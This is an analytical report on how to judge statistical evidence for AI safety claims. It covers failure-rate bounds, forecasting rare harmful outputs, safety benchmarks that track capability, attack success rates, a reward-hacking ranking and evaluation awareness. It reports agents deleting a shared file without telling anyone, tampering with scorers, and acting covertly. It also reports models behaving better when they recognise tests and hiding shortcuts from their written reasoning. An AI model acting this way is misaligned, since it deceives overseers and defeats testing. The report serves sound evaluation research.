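Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates. If a model handles one prompt well, it will probably handle its near-copies well too, so the copies add little evidence. Kaur uses a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 1,000 prompts written from 40 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 1,000 prompts therefore count as about 294 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports "below 1%" instead of "below 0.3%". Such a test gives no information about how failures cluster, so the tester has to get ρ from another source.

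The same issue applies to the Pieces summaries. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. One confusing medical record could cause the same error in several summaries, so a reviewer learns less from checking all 14 summaries for one patient than from checking one summary for each of 14 patients.

Testers can also count the wrong thing. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The result is therefore a failure rate per prompt, but a user's chance of receiving a harmful response depends on the rate per response.

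Unrepresentative inputs are a worse problem, because running more trials doesn't fix it. A million clean replies to English questions give no upper bound on the failure rate in Portuguese. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. Some difference is expected, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and the messages came mostly from ordinary users. But a company can't use a clean benchmark result to make claims about everyday use without further argument.

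Attackers don't pick their inputs at random. If one message in a million breaks a safeguard and somebody posts it online, the people who copy it will succeed far more often than one time in a million. The simplest attack is to repeat the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

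A skilled tester who adapts to each reply is a better guide to what attackers can do, but such attempts are hard to count. If an expert sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. That one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose the expert's method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a model withstands it, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If the method instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. To know which case applies, a laboratory has to try the method on models it knows to be unsafe and on models it knows to be acceptable. Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report even how often their methods break the unsafe models.

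Finally, changing the model restarts the count. In 2023 the chief executive of Pieces said its error rate was "improving rapidly". If so, results from the earliest summaries could make the current product look worse than it is. But an update can also introduce new failures, and then old results make the product look too safe. A company that releases a new version every month would need 300,000 new trials each month to keep claiming a rate below 1 in 100,000, unless it could show that the change didn't matter.

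### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Regulators expect the most critical systems on a passenger aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test to confirm that rate would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

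Two papers from 1993 drew the same conclusion about software. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* showed that a period of running without failure is weak evidence about a much longer future period. If an observer starts with no strong opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is about one half.

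*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, examines a possible shortcut, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system acts on a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, their small failure rates multiply into a much smaller one. Butler and Finelli argue that establishing this independence would take the same infeasible amount of testing. Makers of AI products may be tempted to assume independence too. If a model and its filter each fail 1 time in 1,000, the product fails 1 time in a million only if inputs that fool the model are no more likely than others to fool the filter.

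Kalra and Paddock calculated this for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

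Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, since a company can generate 300,000 short replies quickly and cheaply. Judging those replies accurately is harder, and long tasks by AI agents are expensive to run. Very low failure rates are possible, as passenger aircraft show, but the evidence for such a rate has to come partly from something other than counting failures in a test, such as knowledge of how the system works or a long record of use.

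### Forecasting rare behaviour

A count of failures doesn't show how likely each request was to cause one. Two requests might both get a refusal when a tester tries each once, even if the first would produce a harmful answer one time in fifty and the second one time in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use such differences in probability to predict failures that a small test hasn't yet produced.

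One way to forecast failures beyond the test set is to estimate the probability that each test request elicits the forbidden behaviour, then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. As an invented example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed 1 time in 100, and the worst in 100,000 will succeed 1 time in 10. A developer could forecast this after testing only 1,000 requests, none with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

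Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

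The new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by an average factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a developer who should be worried.

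In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were more accurate in that experiment, with an average error equivalent to a factor of about 1.5.

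Jones and colleagues assumed that real requests would resemble the test requests and that attackers would not adapt to the model's replies. Their largest forecasts covered deployments about a thousand times bigger than the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. They expect the method to work at that scale but haven't shown that it does. Each line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky sample can badly skew the forecast.

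Later work has reduced the number of replies needed to estimate the probabilities themselves. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the change. If a harmful reply is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

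*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* takes a related approach to fine-tuned models, exaggerating the failure until it is common enough to measure and then using that measurement to estimate the original rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead concentrates testing on the kinds of question where failures are most common, though its experiments tested three small models on school mathematics problems generated from templates.

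A company that offers a forecast as evidence should call it a forecast and state its likely error. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 requests to predict the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, their average error was equivalent to a factor of about 20. If a forecast of 1 in 100,000 were too low by that much, the true rate would be 1 in 5,000. Buyers would also struggle to check the figure, because sellers of closed models don't normally give the access needed to alter a model's internal activity.

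## Does a better benchmark score show a safer model?

A better score on a safety benchmark is good evidence of a safer model only if the benchmark measures the property it is named after and both models were scored on the same test. Even then, the improvement may have come entirely from general capability rather than safety work. That matters a lot to a funder paying for safety research, but much less to a customer who just wants fewer failures.

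### Measuring the overlap with capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues published a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly tracks general capability. The invented example below applies it to five models. Higher scores are better in every column. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Reasoning | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding flattery |
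|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 | −2.4 | 35 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 40 | −0.8 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0.0 | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 50 | 1.2 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 70 | 2.1 | 75 | 60 | 60 |

Knowledge, maths and reasoning are ordinary capability benchmarks. Rescaling each of these columns to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, called the first principal component. In this example the weights are 0.63, 0.53 and 0.56, and the component accounts for 83% of the variation in the three columns. Each model's capability score is its value on this component.

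The last step compares the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. It is −0.1 for resisting jailbreaks and −0.8 for avoiding flattery. A team that trained a larger version of model E without doing any safety work could therefore expect a better score for truthfulness and probably a worse one for avoiding flattery.

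Ren and colleagues applied this method to 26 chat models that anyone can download, using 12 capability benchmarks. The first component accounted for about 71% of the variation. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Some of the results were:

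| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of replies people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks | −0.31 |
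| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY is listed as a safety benchmark because researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Ren and colleagues object that it is just a reading test. They found high correlations with general capabilities for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

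How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as what it tests. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy was 0.96 when they measured it by the Brier score, a common formula, but 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone. The Brier score gives a higher correlation because it also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer to a set of yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.09. A company could present the second model as much better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

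BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, shows a similar pattern. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model that picks an answer anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others include that information and serve as a comparison. Scores correlated with capability at −0.37 on the incomplete questions and 0.77 on the complete ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind and other developers for reporting scores on the complete questions as a safety result.

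### Is a gain from capability a real gain?

A high correlation shows that a score can rise without any safety work, but the improvement may still be real. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, patients who ask it about medicine are better off, whatever the reason. The seller can truthfully say that the new version repeats fewer myths than the old one, but can't credit the company's safety research on that evidence alone.

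Ren and colleagues are stricter. They think developers should claim improved safety only when safety has improved by more than the general growth in capability would produce, which they call "differential" progress. Their main reason is that a more capable model can also do more harm, so its overall risk may be higher even if it repeats fewer myths. This is a good argument against the claim "our new model is safer", but a weak one against the narrower claim about medical myths.

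Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow, since larger models will probably solve the others anyway. This is a reasonable way to divide a research budget, but people who use today's models may not want to wait. Ren and colleagues also warn funders about "safety by association", which means treating research as relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

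A team can show that its method works by applying it to one of two copies of the same model and giving both copies the same tests. If the treated copy scores better, the benchmark's correlation with capability across other models hardly matters, though the team should also check whether the method made the model more capable. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of making this comparison would last. They point to research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures, where early measures controlled for capability but later work moved away from them. Their doubt is a reason to check whether a proposal includes the comparison, but it doesn't count against a proposal that does.

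The correlations are also less precise than they look. Eight of the 26 models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5, and probably share many quirks. Even with 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.68, so a benchmark just under the cut-off for a "low" correlation may not differ from one well above it.

Correlation doesn't establish the cause either. The developers of the most capable chat models may also have spent the most on safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. Ren and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis on base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, so differences in chat training can't be the whole explanation.

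A low correlation with general capabilities doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations need care too. A company could get an excellent score on WMDP by selling a model that knows very little about anything, though Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark unlikely to help with safetywashing because larger models score worse on it.

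### Newer models

A 2024 study found that around half of safety benchmarks track capability, but the models it covered are now far behind the best. Later studies have looked at newer models on other benchmarks, without repeating the whole analysis. Most found that safety and capability were only loosely related.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the highest-rated models, was among the most inclined to misbehave. Ren and colleagues had analysed LMArena ratings as an alignment benchmark, because the ratings record human preferences. The same rating can therefore be presented as evidence of alignment in one document and of capability in another.

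*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is about applying human rights to people's lives, compared models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score of all 15 models, more than a point above Kimi K2.6, but scored barely higher than Kimi K2.6 on avoiding harm.

These results are more consistent with the 2024 ones than they seem. Both newer benchmarks test what models do or how their replies might hurt someone, while many of the high correlations in 2024 came from tests of what models know. Ren and colleagues noticed the same difference between ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and their two tests of behavioural tendencies, but they warned against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark.

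The choice of models can also change the answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited safety benchmarks for AI agents. Two benchmarks seemed to rank models in opposite orders in a small set of models, but the pattern disappeared in a set of 18. The main component of the scores also changed when the auditors left out Meta's models. Anyone who cites a correlation in a pitch or a proposal should list the models behind it.

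### Does the score measure the property?

A benchmark is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Ren and colleagues' test can reveal when a "safety" score is really a capability score, but a benchmark can be invalid in other ways too.

A model can achieve a perfect refusal rate on a set of harmful requests by refusing everything, including harmless questions such as how to kill weeds. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on three benchmarks that reward refusal, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on one that penalises refusing harmless requests.

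The analysis also found that no single "safety" factor could explain the scores. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models, while three accounted for 77%. TruthfulQA belonged to a factor almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses. If a company averages such benchmarks into one safety score, a buyer can't tell which kind of safety improved, or whether another kind got worse.

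Incompetence can look like safety as well. A phone assistant that can't find the "Send" button will never send a fraudulent message. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) dealt with this by counting separately whether a model took any relevant action at a risky moment and whether the action it took was safe. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were almost equally good at ordinary phone tasks, scoring 53.0% and 52.8%. But when they did act at risky moments, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent only 31.4%. Across the eight models tested, skill at ordinary tasks had a correlation of 0.91 with taking a relevant action and 0.24 with choosing safely. (With so few models, the second figure could easily be far from the true one.)

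Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that validity problems were common. They classed 170, or 81%, as testing only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour, so a good score on the other 208 can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. Only 72 of the 210 specified which risks they left out.

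Most of the benchmarks also don't measure how severe a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. By that measure, a model that insults 1% of users is as unsafe as one that gives 1% of users instructions for making a nerve agent. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, but only 14 of those include a principled reason for their scale.

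A model's failure rate on a benchmark also differs from its failure rate in use, because some requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of test requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often real users make requests of that kind. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real chats, about 500 messages per million were requests about self-harm and 1,400 were requests involving hate or toxicity. By this method, the model would fail to refuse about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful or toxic ones per million messages. The second failure would be about six times as common as the first, although the two refusal rates look similar. The estimate assumes that the model treats real requests like test requests, which may be wrong, and it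 doesn't show which failures do more harm.

Some benchmarks ask a model what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The widely cited TrustLLM, for example, tells the model that it is a babysitter and offers two options, one of which is to expose the child to something potentially lethal. Choosing the other option shows that the model can recognise the acceptable answer. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that this choice doesn't show how an agent built on the same model would behave.

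They identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent. The morally important facts take up a few lines in a questionnaire, while an agent might have to notice them among lunch plans, emails and fire-safety documents. An agent can take any action its tools allow, instead of choosing from a short list. It also interacts with its surroundings over many steps, and the software around the model structures its planning. In one of their examples, a model answering a questionnaire reads that the company will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work out the situation for itself, and nobody would ask it whether it would make a copy.

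Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that nobody yet knows how well a model's answers predict its actions. Their criticism doesn't apply to using a questionnaire only to measure moral knowledge. But it does apply to MACHIAVELLI, a text-adventure benchmark that passed Ren and colleagues' test because its scores didn't rise with capability. A benchmark can therefore measure something other than capability and still be a poor guide to behaviour.

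A benchmark can stop being a valid measure once developers train for it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

### Comparing attack success rates

People pitching a safeguard often claim that it cuts the attack success rate from, say, 40% to 2%. The drop is impressive only if both rates were measured with the same harmful requests, attacks, number of attempts and definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) argue that published comparisons often don't meet such conditions.

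Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and holds competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. It reports 5.7 million attempts in these competitions, of which 2.8% succeeded, and 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 succeeded at least once. The "success rate" is therefore 2.8% per attempt or 26% per participant, and a company could quote whichever suits it.

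Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL also has two very different attack success rates. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, attackers broke it on 11.4% of attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 94.3% success rate with 15 attempts on a different Gray Swan test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. That presumably means that at least one of the 15 attempts worked. If each attempt independently had an 11.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.886<sup>15</sup>, or about 84%. Most of the gap could therefore come from counting sets of 15 attempts instead of single attempts, though the attacks were different too.

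A benchmark score also depends on whether humans or automated judges count the failures. In Moshood and colleagues' tests of system-card claims, human checkers confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automated judges had flagged. A company that used the automated count for a rival's product and the human count for its own would seem far ahead even if the two products were equally safe.

Attackers adapt to safeguards, and many published defences failed once testers did the same. A success rate measured with old attacks is therefore weak evidence about a new safeguard. Buyers should ask whether the testers knew how the safeguard worked and had time to try to beat it.

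### "Our most aligned model" and a ranking of cheating

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, including one for "reward hacking", or cheating to complete a task. One agent in this test had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. According to Faisal, it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Other agents tampered with the software that scored their work.

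The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Results for 9 of the 20 models were:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
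| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's design avoids several of the problems above. It tests agents' behaviour instead of asking them about it, applies the same test to every developer's models, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan also pays for its public evaluations itself, but it sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

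The ranking is strong evidence of large differences, since chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. It also refutes any claim that one of these agents never cheats, because even the best of the 20 was caught cheating. The ranking is much weaker evidence of small differences. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, is uncertain. With only 25 scenarios, one unusual scenario can move a model several places, and repeating it five times doesn't fix that.

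An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario should avoid the first model, even though the two rank equally. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can look up the most relevant ones.

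Claude Opus 5's cheating rate of 14.1% doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that it was the company's most aligned model to date on its own audit. The claim compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, so lower rates for OpenAI's models or later Anthropic models don't count against it. A lower rate for an earlier Claude model would count against it only if "most aligned" were read to cover more than the audit.

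The same limit would apply if OpenAI used the ranking to call GPT-6.2 Astra the most aligned model in the world. Astra had the lowest cheating rate of 20 models on one test, but the order is different on other tests. For example, Google's newest Gemini models had middling results on cheating but were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in what they read. The data don't show how much weight each test should have in an overall judgement of alignment.

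Cheating rates also depend on the task and on what the agent is told. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study of 22 models on 23 such tasks. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instruction against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but such instructions made four of the models cheat more. A company that deploys an agent with its own instructions may therefore see a very different cheating rate from the one in a public ranking.

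## Can tests show that a model is aligned if it recognises them?

Good test results can't show that a model is aligned if recognising a test makes it behave better. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass, as would one that behaves well everywhere. How much this weakens a claim depends on how often the model recognises tests and how it behaves when it does.

### How little a pass can mean

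Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is "test-dependent", meaning that it behaves well when it recognises a test and misbehaves whenever it doesn't. If it isn't test-dependent, it passes any given test 99% of the time. A test-dependent model that recognises 95% of tests will pass 95% of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is test-dependent after one pass is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096

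The buyer's suspicion has fallen from 10% to 9.6%, so the test was hardly worth running. A pass means more if the model is worse at recognising tests:

| Share of tests a test-dependent model recognises | Suspicion after one pass | Suspicion after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 2.2% | Under 0.001% |

The last column assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the model. If all ten tests contain the same giveaway, such as a file of passwords left in plain view, the buyer learns almost nothing from ten passes. Mayo would say such tests are not severe for this flaw.

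A failure is much more informative than a pass. With the numbers in the first row, one failure would raise the buyer's suspicion from 10% to 36%. But a critic can't assume that every failure in a simulation predicts real behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, notes that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

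### How often models recognise tests

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes or in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models using a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from deployment prompts at the best layer. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The result shows that the models' internal activity contains some information about the difference, but not that the models use it.

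The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues, concludes that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct" and that models now distinguish tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

Anthropic's recent system cards include a measure of whether models recognise tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from the company's automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

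These figures are hard to use because, as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might refuse a dangerous request it would have accepted, or it might just add a polite note saying that the scenario looks artificial. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness reduces its confidence in the results, but a percentage of transcripts isn't enough to work out how much to discount them. Readers would also need to know the size and direction of the effect on behaviour.

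Test awareness also weakens an earlier Anthropic argument. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic considered whether deception could be distorting its evidence, and one heading in its answer was "Limited Capability for Subtle Reasoning about Evaluation". That claim is harder to rely on when the company's own readings link test awareness to a choice in 43% of audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

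Anthropic also raised its overall assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating for Mythos 5.2 is still "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the 5.2 card.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A seller can't honestly describe that outcome as a pass or a fail.

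### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test and still behave as it would outside one. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

One way is to alter its internal activity. In a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated with fakery or fiction, and suppressed some of them. When it suppressed features for "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This is what one would expect if some of its good behaviour depended on recognising tests. (Suppressing a feature can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the experiment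 is more convincing if suppressing random features does not have the same effect.)

An easier way is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment built to tempt agents into cheating and added one line at the start, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the chart covers a single environment.

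peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from a public benchmark whose scoring had real flaws instead of a planted temptation, and it exploited them. On peralice's own set of planted temptations, it had cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But peralice's impression was that the two models lied, overclaimed and exploited weak scoring about equally often. If that is right, a low cheating rate on planted temptations partly measures how good a model is at spotting them.

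However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are in a test, this has little effect on what they do. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied behaved *less* safely in tests than in comparable real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond.

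Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that models respond to what they think a test is for. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that believes it is in a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would have followed in real use.

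This may explain why peralice got a different result. The added line told Fable 5.2 that it was in a test and also that the test measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the test's purpose.

A result of "no change" is also easy to misread. If a model behaves the same after being told that it is being tested, it may behave that way whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have already recognised this one. A seller who reports this result should therefore also report how often the model recognised the test without being told.

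### Training against covert actions

Evaluation awareness makes it especially hard to support a claim that training has made a model safer, because the training may improve the model's recognition of tests as well as its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, faced this problem in 2025 when they studied training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests, and cites OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples.

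An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and does so 12.5% of the time when it doesn't. Before training, it recognises 20% of tests, so testers see covert actions in 0.8 × 12.5%, or 10%, of runs. After training, it recognises 92% of tests, and the observed rate drops to 0.08 × 12.5%, or 1%. The developer could truthfully report a tenfold reduction in testing, although the model is as likely as before to act covertly when it thinks nobody is testing it.

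The same figures would appear if the training had worked and recognition had nothing to do with it. To distinguish these explanations, the developer can report the rate separately for runs in which the model seemed to recognise the test and runs in which it didn't. In the example, the rate for the runs without apparent recognition would stay at 12.5%. This check is imperfect because those runs may differ in other ways, such as being easier. Changing whether the model believes it is being tested, while keeping the task the same, gives better evidence.

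### When the indicator improves and the behaviour doesn't

Many of these checks rely on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Developers read it for signs that the model is planning to cheat or has noticed that it is being tested. This works only as long as the model writes such things down.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

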